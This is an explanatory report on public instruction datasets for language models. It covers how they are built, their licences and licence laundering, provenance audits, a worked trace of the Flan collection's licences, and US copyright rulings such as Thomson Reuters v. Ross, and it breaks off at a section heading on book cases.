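# Governing Public Instruction Datasets: Licences, Harmful Content, Personal Data, Documentation and Filtering

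## What public instruction datasets are and how their problems arise

A public instruction dataset is a freely downloadable set of requests paired with responses, which developers use to train a language model to do what people ask. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, but that alone does not make it useful to talk to. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, usually responded to plain requests with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Training on instruction data fixes much of this problem. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 129 public datasets with more than 673 million entries, published by people ranging from AI researchers to ordinary chatbot users. Anyone who reuses one of these datasets also takes on its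 problems, such as a missing licence or a stranger's phone number.

### Training on examples and on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on example requests and good responses. Suppose the request is "Put this in the past tense: the committee meets on Friday" and the response is "The committee met on Friday." The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the recorded response becomes more probable after that request. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, minimised a quantity that one can write as

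L = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where tⱼ is the j-th token (a word or a piece of one), and mⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to the response and 0 if it belongs to the request. The model therefore learns to write responses and uses the request only as context. This matters when someone judges a dataset. An abusive request with a polite refusal after it teaches something quite different from an abusive response, though both sit in the same published file.

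Preference data adds a comparison between responses. For the example above, it could include a second response, "The committee will meet on Friday", and a note that an annotator judged the first one better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both kinds of data to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning. For another set of 33,000 prompts, they ranked several outputs from best to worst. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings, then tuned the first to produce outputs that the second scored highly. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

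A modest amount of instruction data can greatly change a model's behaviour. OpenAI did not release its own data, and much of the public data exists because other people wanted a substitute.

### Four ways of making the data

The simplest method is to have people write both the instructions and the responses. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) described how the software company Databricks asked its 5,000 employees for questions and answers, summaries and creative prose, which became Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 records. Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia, from which they copied reference passages for some kinds of task. Even a dataset written by hand can therefore contain other people's text, and the copied passages remained subject to Wikipedia's licence conditions. Databricks also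 kept its guidelines short so that more employees would finish, and warned that the records might be less consistent as a result.

Volunteers can do the same work. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who produced most of a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The volunteers also ranked alternative replies to the same message, so the dataset serves as preference data too. The organisers acknowledged that a few heavy contributors supplied a significant share of the text and that some people may have used automated tools to enter theirs. They also reported that 89.1% of annotators identified as male, though this is a rough figure from a survey of 270 people on the project's chat server. Moderators removed harmful messages but may have missed some.

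Writing instruction examples by hand is slow. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports a year of work with 2,997 contributors in 119 countries, which produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages. The same project produced 513 million entries, about 2,500 times as many, by reworking and translating existing datasets.

The second method is to recycle existing datasets. Researchers in language processing had long compiled labelled tasks, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. A template turns the review into a request ("Is this review positive or negative?") and the label into the response. Reversing the pair creates another task, writing a positive review. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gathered 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples this way, mostly from earlier collections that had themselves absorbed older datasets. Each of those older datasets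 has its own authors and conditions, which are easy to overlook once everything has the same format.

Recycled tasks also differ from what people ask for in practice. Ouyang and colleagues found that, on requests from OpenAI's customers, GPT-3 trained on the 2021 version of Flan won only 29.8% of the time against GPT-3 trained on their contractors' demonstrations. Translation adds further distortions, since a question about American life that is machine-translated into Yoruba still doesn't reflect what a Yoruba speaker would ask.

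A model can also generate the data. For Self-Instruct, Wang, Kordi and colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks with their labmates. In each round, their program prompted GPT-3 to write new instructions, using eight from the pool as examples, six written by humans and two by the model. GPT-3 then supplied inputs and answers, and a filter removed any instruction worded too much like an existing one, leaving 52,445 instructions. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct and acceptable answer. The team thought the noise tolerable because most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly right, and GPT-3 did follow instructions far better after training on the data. The wrong answers are a more serious problem for anyone who needs the data to be accurate than the team judged them to be.

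Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) used the same method with a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and acknowledged hallucination (fluent invention of facts), toxicity and stereotypes in the model trained on the data. Generated data also raises a legal complication, because commercial providers set terms for how customers may use the output.

The last method is to collect real conversations with chatbots. Users of the ShareGPT website published their exchanges with ChatGPT, and other people compiled these into datasets. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed, and then confirmed, that their chats could be logged and released. They collected 1,039,785 conversations. Posting a conversation on a website is weaker evidence of consent to training than WildChat's two-step agreement.

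Chat logs contain whatever people ask of a chatbot, including requests a curator would never have commissioned. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, against 0.53% in OpenAssistant and 0.01% in Alpaca. People also disclose private details in chats, which the WildChat team tried to remove with software before release. Because a commercial model wrote the responses, chat logs have the problems of both human and generated text.

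### From dataset to model

These datasets are usually combined. Curators repackage many of them as a collection, and a developer then picks datasets, in chosen proportions, to make the mixture for one model. A well-documented case is Tülu, a family of models that Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained in 2023. They started from Meta's LLaMA model and used a mixture of seven datasets. Four were human-written or recycled: Flan, Dolly, OpenAssistant and a set of worked reasoning examples. The other three, ShareGPT and two relatives of Alpaca, contained text from OpenAI's models. The developers of Vicuna, an earlier chatbot, had trained on ShareGPT conversations but never released their exact data, so the Tülu team used a reproduction that a pseudonymous account had uploaded.

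The team had a real incentive to accept such material, despite the awkward conditions attached to it. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 45.2 across six tests when trained on the full mixture, and 39.2 when trained on only the four datasets without OpenAI text. Most of the gain came from coding and from open-ended requests. GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers, and the team found that it favoured long and varied ones, so the true benefit may be smaller.

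Different people handle the data at each stage, and those at later stages know less about it. The writers and chatbot users know what they typed and where they copied any of it from. Curators decide what to keep and choose a licence for the dataset. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub display the licence that the uploader declares. The model developer may look only at that licence label.

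A dataset's licence label can be very unreliable. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists repackaged ShareGPT conversations under CC0 (a waiver of all rights), Apache 2.0 and MIT. The repackagers wrote neither the users' requests nor ChatGPT's responses, and it is doubtful that they could license either. Large licence audits have since tried to measure how common such mismatches are.

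### Licences and contracts

In nearly every country, copyright arises automatically when a person writes something original, without registration or a notice. If a dataset has no licence, its authors therefore keep their rights by default, and anyone reusing it needs either permission or a legal exception. Bare facts and very short phrases generally fall outside copyright, so protection can vary between records in the same dataset.

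A licence is the rights holder's permission, with any conditions attached. The licences on instruction datasets fall into a few families.

| Family | Typical licence | What the reuser must do | Example dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence text and notices | OpenAssistant (Apache 2.0) |
| Attribution | CC BY | Credit the creator and indicate changes | Phoenix-sft-data-v1 |
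| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | Give credit, and share adapted versions under the same or a compatible licence | Dolly |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Give credit, and avoid commercial use | Alpaca |
| Behavioural restrictions | OpenRAIL, AI2 ImpACT | Stay away from prohibited uses and pass the restrictions on | WildChat, at its 2024 release |

A licence can combine conditions, as CC BY-NC-SA does. Some licences suit data poorly. Several Chinese datasets in the survey by Liu and colleagues carry the GPL, a share-alike licence for software, and it is unclear what its duty to provide source code means for a file of questions and answers. Licences are also easy to misreport. The survey lists Alpaca's data as Apache 2.0, but the project's own notice, reproduced in Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca*, puts the dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0. Most likely, someone mistook the licence for the accompanying code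 for the licence for the data.

Curators can license only what they own, which may be just the templates and the arrangement. Liu and colleagues note that anyone who uses a dataset built from other datasets must also follow the licences of those sources. For example, if one dataset in a collection of a thousand has a non-commercial condition, that condition still binds the reuser even if the collection is labelled Apache 2.0.

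Terms of use are a different instrument. They form a contract between a service and its customer, and Alpaca shows the two side by side. The programmer Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, quoted Stanford's reasons for prohibiting commercial use. One was that Meta had released LLaMA under a non-commercial licence, which Alpaca inherited. Another was that OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to develop competing models with text-davinci-003. (Stanford also said that its safety measures were inadequate.)

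Meta's condition applies to LLaMA itself, so anyone who copies LLaMA needs Meta's permission and has to accept the limits on that permission. OpenAI's condition is part of an agreement that Stanford accepted, but someone else who downloads the Alpaca file has made no agreement with OpenAI and may not be bound. The distinction is not always clear, because some courts treat licences as contracts, and a hosting site that makes people accept conditions before downloading may create a separate contract.

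### Why defects are hard to correct

When a curator corrects the original file, existing copies stay as they were. Databricks labels its own Dolly repository CC BY-SA 3.0 and has updated the data with fixes. Hugging Face's *databricks_dolly_15k*, a repackaged copy, carried the label CC BY 3.0, which omits the share-alike condition. Another copy, on the hosting site DagsHub, had the same label, although its description still named the share-alike licence. It also listed 15,015 records, whereas Liu and colleagues count 15,011. Losing licence conditions through repackaging is known as licence laundering, and a mistyped label can cause this without any bad intent.

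Defects in a dataset can spread to datasets derived from it. Bactrian-X machine-translated the prompts from Alpaca and Dolly into 51 languages, used an OpenAI model to answer them, and released the result under a non-commercial licence. If Databricks deletes a faulty prompt from Dolly, its translations will remain in Bactrian-X, and a search for the English wording will not find them.

A trained model is even harder to correct. Each training step adjusts the weights in response to a batch of examples at once, and every later step builds on the result. No group of weights corresponds to one record, so a developer cannot simply delete that record from the model. The reliable fix is to go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and train it again without the offending data. This is practical for a small model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on WildChat data with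 four graphics processors. But the developer first has to learn of the defect, and retraining does not fix copies of the old model that other people have already downloaded or datasets they have generated with it.

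## Tracing a dataset's sources and finding its real licence

A wrong licence causes the least trouble if it is found before training. To find one, a reuser has to check the licence shown on the hosting site against what the dataset's creators wrote about their own data, then do the same for every older dataset inside it. The best-documented method comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and legal experts. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and applies it to 1,858 datasets. A team at Queen's University in Canada has since traced licences from datasets into the models trained on them and the software that uses those models.

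### The procedure

The group's annotators took each dataset through five steps:

1. They collected every licence that anyone had stated for the dataset: on GitHub, on Hugging Face, on Papers with Code (an index of research papers and their datasets), in the paper that introduced it, and in the collection that had absorbed it.
2. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data, and set aside licences for the accompanying code. A licence counted if the GitHub repository mentioned it in reference to the data, if the creators themselves had set the label on Hugging Face, or if a paper or page linked to a licence for that specific dataset and the link came from the creators.
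3. They recorded the type of licence, such as MIT or CC BY-SA. Unusual terms went down as "Custom", and a dataset without any licence for its data went down as "Unspecified". If a dataset had several licences, they listed them all.
4. They classified the dataset by three features: whether it is open to commercial use, whether reusers must credit the source, and whether adapted versions must keep the same licence. Where the listed licences differed on a feature, the strictest one decided it.
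5. They noted where the text came from, who made the dataset, and how often people had downloaded and cited it.

The last step came from conversations with practitioners, who consider more than the licence when deciding how much risk to take. A company's lawyers may accept a GitHub licence even though it might cover only the code, or refuse anything made by a competitor.

The second step probably catches the most errors. A GitHub repository usually has one licence file, which a programmer chose for the code, and whoever later uploads the data to Hugging Face may label the data with that licence. Mahari and colleagues concluded that contributors often make this mistake, and someone probably made it with Alpaca.

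The annotators recorded two licences for WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset of questions with ranked answers: Apache 2.0 and CC BY-SA 4.0. Both allow commercial use, but CC BY-SA has a share-alike condition, so under the strictest-licence rule the whole dataset counts as commercially usable and share-alike.

The rule is cautious but crude. Sometimes a creator offers two licences as alternatives, and a reuser may pick the easier one. In other cases the licences cover different parts of the data and contradict each other. Two share-alike licences can each require that the combined work carry that licence and no other, so nobody can comply with both, yet the rule would classify the combined work only as "share-alike". A tracer should therefore keep the full list of licences as well as the final category. Saving a dated copy of the page where each licence appeared also helps, because developers sometimes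 revise licences after a release.

All of this establishes only what the creators declared, and they may not have had the right to declare it. Mahari and colleagues observed that most developers seem to assume that they alone own their datasets, so it's important to know where the text came from. To find out, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers went through roughly 500 papers, with GPT-4 extracting passages they might have missed. The most common source was Wikipedia, at 14.6% of datasets, while 7% came from web pages that the creators didn't identify and so couldn't be traced further.

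### The 2023 baseline

The audit covered 44 collections of instruction and preference data, including Flan, Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2024, according to MIT News, but the data dates from 2023, so the numbers are best read as a historical baseline. The annotators compared their own findings with the labels on three sites. The last row of this table is calculated from their published counts.

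| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with no licence stated | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Label in the same use category as the annotators' | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Label too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Of the labels allowing commercial use, share that the annotators confirmed | 67% | 38% | 89% |

After the review, 30.7% of the datasets still had no licence. For more than half of the datasets with no licence listed on the hosting sites, then, the creators had stated one elsewhere and the uploaders had left it out, so it is worth looking further when a label is blank.

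The "too permissive" figures include restricted datasets that a site displayed with no licence at all, which accounts for 374 of the 544 cases on GitHub. A missing licence doesn't lead anyone to believe that commercial use is allowed, so the last row of the table is more useful for judging an actual label. On Hugging Face, the most popular site, 462 datasets had labels allowing commercial use, and the annotators agreed for only 176 of them. They found no licence for another 164. For the other 122, about a quarter of the total, they found that the creators had apparently restricted the data to non-commercial or academic use.

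Of the datasets released in 2023, 61% were non-commercial or academic-only, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. Much of the increase probably came from text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of use made up 12.3% of all the licences recorded. They are a contract, but the annotators counted them as a non-commercial licence for simplicity, and counting them differently would lower the 61% figure. Creators had also become more careful about stating terms. Between half and four fifths of new datasets had no licence before 2022, compared with only 12% in 2023. Some of the increase in restrictions may therefore reflect terms that earlier creators would have wanted but never wrote down.

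The preprint of the audit gives inconsistent figures for two other licence conditions. In the main text, 85% of dataset licences require attribution and 30% have a share-alike clause, but a chart caption gives 73% and 33%. The two pairs may have different denominators. Both show that most licences require attribution and about a third have a share-alike clause, but quoting more exact figures from the preprint would be unwise.

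The audit's percentages also depend on how it counted datasets. Five of the collections (xP3x, Flan, CommitPackFT and two versions of Tasksource) supplied 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets. CommitPackFT counted as 277, apparently one for each programming language, while ShareGPT and Alpaca counted as one each. The annotators also left in duplicates where collections overlapped. The percentages therefore mostly describe recycled academic tasks and code, and are less informative about the chat data that developers were most eager to use in 2023.

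Even careful reviewers get licences wrong. In the same year as the audit, Wang and colleagues listed the licences of the datasets they had considered for Tülu. Apart from Flan, nine of these datasets also appear in the audit's list, and the two teams disagreed about the licences of five.

| Dataset | Wang and colleagues | Mahari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 |
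| Code Alpaca | Apache 2.0 | Unspecified |
| GPT-4 Alpaca | Apache 2.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Baize | GPL 3.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| ShareGPT | Apache 2.0 | Unspecified |

Some of these disagreements look like the confusion between code and data again. The GPL is a software licence, so the Tülu team probably took Baize's licence from its code. For ShareGPT, they described one uploader's copy. In three of the five cases, a cautious company would use the dataset if it relied on one list and avoid it if it relied on the other. Checking one expert's list against another's takes a few minutes, and a disagreement is a good reason to go back to the creators' own pages.

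### Following licences into models and software

The three audits from Queen's University all began with models on Hugging Face whose developers had named their training datasets. The researchers then searched GitHub for software that loads those models, and compared the licences along each chain from dataset to model to application. The audits share a team and much of their data, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also cover every kind of AI dataset, including images, so none of their percentages is a rate for instruction data alone.

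#### Conflicting licences

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (September 2025) reported on metadata from 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They picked 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched Python files on GitHub for the models' names. To make sure that a program used the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, they analysed the structure of the code and looked for commands that load models. This left 136,375 repositories.

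The team then wrote a set of rules for which licences can follow which. Two licences conflict when one requires something the other forbids. Under these rules, 17.5% of dataset-to-model links and 35.5% of model-to-application links were in conflict. Only 3.9% of the links from share-alike datasets led to a model with a share-alike licence. The team estimated that model developers could have resolved 78% of the dataset-to-model conflicts by choosing a different licence for the model. Many of the rest involved conditions that changing the model's licence would not remove, such as a ban on commercial use.

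The rate of licence conflicts depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. For links from model to application, it fell from 35.5% to 3.2% under the rules behind the European Commission's Licensing Assistant, and to 1.1% under those from an earlier academic study. Most of the difference comes from licences with behavioural restrictions, such as OpenRAIL, which the older rules don't cover. In 84.9% of the model-to-application conflicts, an application with a permissive licence used a model whose licence had behavioural restrictions.

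Probably not all of these were breaches. The team reads such licences as letting a developer put new code under a different licence, provided the original terms stay with the model. Many programs on GitHub also contain no copy of the model and download it from Hugging Face when they run. An MIT label on such a program covers the program, and its author may never have distributed the model. The 35.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many applications break a licence, but it is decent evidence that application developers rarely take the model's licence into account.

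#### Missing licence texts

Anyone who reuses permissively licensed work must keep its licence text and notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked whether that material was there to pass on. They examined supply chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label, covering 1,015 datasets. They ran ScanCode, a program that compares files with known licence texts, and counted a text as present if at least 90% of it matched.

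The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets. Only 23 of the 1,015 datasets (2.3%) had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a widely used preference dataset labelled MIT, had no licence text. OpenAssistant's repository contained the Apache 2.0 text but named no copyright holder. The presence of that text suggests that the 2023 auditors were mistaken in listing the licence as CC BY 4.0.

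Jewitt and colleagues called this permissive washing, and argued that reuse without the required text may fall outside the licence, leaving the user without permission under ordinary copyright. That risk seems overstated when the creators chose the label themselves. If they marked their own data "MIT", they plainly meant to permit reuse, and it would be strange for them to sue someone for not copying a file they never supplied. The missing text is more serious when a third party uploaded the data, because then there is no document from the rights holder at all. A reuser can add the standard text of Apache 2.0 but can't write a copyright notice without knowing who holds the rights, so it helps to ask the creators to add both.

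The platforms may have encouraged the habit. GitHub projects conventionally keep a licence file at the top level, while Hugging Face asks uploaders to fill in a licence field on the dataset's description page. The audit also left out Creative Commons licences, which are common on instruction data. Version 4.0 of those licences lets distributors link to the licence instead of including its full text, so a missing licence file matters less for datasets that use them.

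Developers also tend to drop notices that do exist. The team found that the model's repository kept the dataset's copyright notice in 16 of 58 links from a fully documented dataset to a model. Of 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application, 121 kept the notice. The team counted only exact matches in wording, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed developers who gave credit in other words.

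In the February audit, only 136,890 of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (7.1%) had metadata naming a training dataset. For the other 92.9%, tracing a licence from the data to the model would require another record, such as a technical paper, if one exists.

#### Licence laundering

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) measured licence laundering in 232,270 chains and distinguished two forms. In the first, a dataset has no declared licence, but a model trained on it has a definite one. In the second, the dataset has a licence, but a different kind of licence replaces it further down the chain.

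The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It is labelled Apache 2.0, and 1,656 applications on GitHub used it. Its developers named 21 training datasets, of which nine had no declared licence and three had share-alike terms. A programmer who read only the licence label on the model's page would not learn about the missing licences or the share-alike terms.

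In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the dataset, the model and the application had no declared licence. In 88.8% of the chains that began with an undeclared dataset, the model had a definite licence. A tenth of the undeclared datasets accounted for 89.5% of these cases, so the creators of a few popular datasets could clear up much of the problem by stating their terms.

For the second form of laundering, the researchers looked at the 87,639 chains in which every component had a declared licence. Of the 15,678 chains that began with share-alike terms, 739 (4.7%) still had them at the application. Permissive terms survived in 95.1% of the chains that began with them. Most of the losses occurred between the dataset and the model, so checking only the model's and application's licences would miss them.

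The gap between the 4.7% and 95.1% survival rates is less dramatic than it looks, because the September 2025 audit counted a licence as surviving whenever the application had one of the same kind, even by coincidence. In that audit, 90.6% of the licences on applications were permissive and only 0.5% were share-alike. If every programmer chose a licence out of habit, without checking the training data, permissive terms would still "survive" about nine times in ten. The figures are consistent with people putting MIT or Apache 2.0 on everything. The result is the same for the person whose share-alike condition was dropped, but habit is easier to change than deliberate evasion, and a warning at upload might help a lot.

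The 62.3% figure is a proportion of chains, so it can't be read as the share of datasets without a licence. A chain is a route from one dataset through one model to one application, and a popular dataset appears in thousands of them. Hugging Face's Wikipedia dataset alone began 4,849 of the fully declared chains. The researchers also counted the label "other" as no licence, although uploaders sometimes use it for custom terms set out elsewhere on the page. They could only study models with declared training data, and nobody knows whether developers who disclose their data are more careful than average about licences.

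#### Labels and legal rights

The three audits compare licence labels and don't establish whether anyone broke the law. Whether a dataset's licence conditions bind a model's developer at all is a separate legal question. The origin of data can matter a great deal even where the label doesn't. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books copied from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label that no rights holder had approved. A US federal court held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The case concerned books used for general training, not instruction data, but an instruction dataset can also carry a label that the rights holders never approved.

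The two groups of auditors also disagree about what a missing licence means. Mahari and colleagues argued that creators who attach no licence have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the dataset as open to commercial use, depending on their country and how much risk they will accept. Jewitt and colleagues treated a missing licence as leaving all rights with the creator, which fits the default rule of copyright better. Mahari and colleagues' view is perhaps a fair guess at what many academics would say if asked, which is a reason to write to the creators. Until they answer, the trace should record "no licence found" and list the places searched.

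Software companies have long had tools that read a program's list of components and flag licence conflicts. According to Jewitt and colleagues, no such tool can trace an AI dataset across Hugging Face and GitHub, so for now someone has to check each layer by hand.

### A worked example: the Flan mixture

Wang and colleagues gave Apache 2.0 as the licence for Flan, the large collection of recycled tasks that formed part of Tülu, but added that the component datasets may not use that licence. A developer who wants to train a commercial model on Flan therefore needs to trace those datasets and check their licences.

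The search starts with the copy that the developer plans to download. One candidate is OpenOrca's *The WHOLE FLAN Collection!*, which is about 300 gigabytes and hosted on Hugging Face. Its label is CC BY 4.0, which contradicts Apache 2.0. The uploaders write in the description that the data is "subject to all the same licensing of the component datasets", so they did not intend the label to be definitive, but a program that filters datasets by licence would use only the label. Under the Data Provenance Initiative's rules, the label doesn't count anyway, because the people who set it did not create the data. The tracer should also check whether each record has kept the name of the task it came from. Without those names, there is no practical way to remove one dataset's examples later, and it may be better to generate a fresh copy.

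The next layer is the collection's origin, a GitHub repository from Google, where the Apache label most likely began. The repository contains code that generates the collection from older datasets. According to the README of *The FLAN Instruction Tuning Repository*, the licence file applies to "the code in this repository"; the README contains no licence for the resulting data. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the licence as Apache 2.0 for one copy of the repository. Apache 2.0 may well cover the templates, which are part of the code, but not the film reviews and exam questions that fill them. The tracer would record this layer as "code: Apache 2.0; data: none stated".

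Google's repository draws on earlier collections of the original datasets, each with its own licence label. One of them is Super-Natural Instructions, a set of tasks with written instructions, which the Tülu team also listed as Apache 2.0. But *The Data Provenance Project* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), an early report on the provenance project, noted that 513 of the collection's 1,556 tasks have the licence "Unknown". The Apache label therefore doesn't show that about a third of the tasks have no known terms. Anyone tracing licences at this layer needs the collection's list of tasks, with the source and licence of each, and should mark every "Unknown" for a further search.

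The tracer then has to check the individual datasets, which takes the most time. Mahari and colleagues counted 450 in their version of Flan and gave its licence as "Various", their term for more than three distinct licences. For each dataset, the tracer would find the original paper and the creators' own page, look for a licence on the data, and save a copy of what is there. The group's published findings for each dataset are a good starting point, but they need checking too, given the disagreements over OpenAssistant and Baize.

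Flan combines many datasets, but Tülu uses only 100,000 of its many millions of examples. Anyone planning to take a similar sample should draw it before tracing any sources, then list the datasets that occur in it and start with those that contribute the most examples.

The last layer is the text inside each dataset. The creators of SQuAD, a reading test included in Flan, took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write over 100,000 questions about them. Whatever licence the creators chose for the questions, the paragraphs still belong to Wikipedia's contributors, who released them under share-alike terms. The tracer should record both licences. Datasets built from news stories or exam papers need the same check, and their sources may have given no permission for reuse.

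Once the layers are recorded, classification is quick. Longpre and colleagues reported that Google trained Flan-T5 on the collection, including some datasets with non-commercial licences. Under the strictest-licence rule, one such dataset makes the whole mixture non-commercial. The mixture also requires attribution, and its Wikipedia text adds a share-alike condition, so its terms are much stricter than Apache 2.0. The developer can still use a large part of Flan by leaving out the restricted datasets, but only if the trace lists them by name.

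Experienced people have made mistakes by skipping this work. In 2023 LMSYS, the research group behind the chatbot Vicuna, released a chat model built on Flan-T5 and described it as "compatible with commercial usage". Longpre and colleagues pointed out that the model still relied on non-commercial datasets.

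## Deciding whether a licence permits training and release

A reuser needs a licence only for acts that copyright or a similar right would otherwise forbid. After tracing a dataset's licences, the reuser therefore still has to find out whether anyone holds rights in the data and whether training on it without a licence would infringe them. If it would, the licence conditions apply, and their effect depends largely on whether the trained model counts as an adaptation of the data. The answers differ between the United States and the European Union, and courts have settled only some of these questions.

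### Who holds copyright in the data

Several parties can own parts of the same record. Mahari and colleagues explain that the writer of a Reddit post normally keeps the copyright in it, while Amazon normally holds the rights to reviews on its platform. Researchers who turn such text into training examples own any original questions and answers they add. In the US, they may also have a copyright in the dataset as a compilation, which protects their selection and arrangement of the records but not the records themselves.

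These layers can have very different terms. Evidence Inference 2.0 is a set of questions about the results of medical trials. Its creators released the questions and annotations under the MIT licence, but the trial reports keep their own licences. For *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) wrote a script to read the licence statement of each of the 2,657 reports used for training. Only 1,431 were under CC BY or CC0, or in the public domain.

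A text needs very little originality to qualify for copyright. In September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit found enough creativity in the headnotes of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, which summarise the points of law in court opinions. Westlaw's editors try to keep each headnote to 800 characters and generally follow the judges' own language, according to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Anyone may copy the answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, but many instruction responses are about as long as a headnote and leave their writers more freedom, so a developer can't assume that they are too short to protect.

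Authors Alliance objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the underlying idea, because protecting the words would amount to protecting the idea. Much instruction data consists of definitions and short factual explanations, so a court that applied merger more broadly would leave many of these records unprotected.

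US copyright also requires a human author, so a response that a model wrote by itself has no copyright there. The model provider's contract may still restrict what its customers do with the response.

### Fair use and data made for training

Training begins with copying, since the developer has to download the file and load it into a computer's memory. In the US, copying a protected work without permission is infringement unless it is fair use. Judges weigh four factors:

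- the purpose of the use, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
- the nature of the work, with more protection for fiction than for factual text
- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the market for the work

Developers who train on scraped books rely heavily on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. A novelist writes for readers, while the developer copies the novel to extract patterns of language. Mahari and colleagues argue that this defence is weaker for instruction datasets, because their creators made them to train models and a developer who trains on them uses them for that same purpose. Fair use is then less likely to apply, and the creators' licence is more likely to govern.

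The argument covers only what the dataset's creators added. In SQuAD, for example, it applies to the crowdworkers' questions but not to the Wikipedia paragraphs, whose authors wrote for human readers.

#### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence was a start-up that built a search engine for legal questions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". This format was close to that of preference data. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the district court found that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling that the copying was not fair use. It was the first US appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material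 can be fair use.

Ross's users saw only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, recounts that the judges considered the purpose of the product, not just the training step. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool that does the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had some ten million free court opinions from which its contractor could have written questions, and the court did not accept convenience as an excuse for copying. The factual nature of headnotes slightly favoured Ross. Ross took less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but this did not help its case because it had taken more than it needed. The market factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

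The reasoning in the case supports Mahari and colleagues' argument, although the case does not test it directly. If training on text written for lawyers was too close to the text's original purpose, training on text written for that use is even closer. The test is indirect because Westlaw's editors wrote the headnotes for lawyers, although Thomson Reuters later trained its own search tool on them. Ross was also more like someone who compiles an instruction dataset from other people's text than someone who downloads a finished one.

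Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractor's copying, so the court didn't have to decide the point. A developer who buys instruction data should still ask what the supplier's writers are working from.

Ross petitioned the full court for review, arguing that the panel had asked the wrong question "at every turn" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, Ross's lawyers plan to petition the Supreme Court, which can decline to hear the case. For now, the decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

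People disagree about how far the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that its fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants. Brinsa points out that Ross's system generated no text and competed directly with the source of its data, so the ruling doesn't decide anything about ChatGPT. That seems right about the holding, though a judge could apply the same reasoning about purpose to a chatbot.

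#### The two book cases

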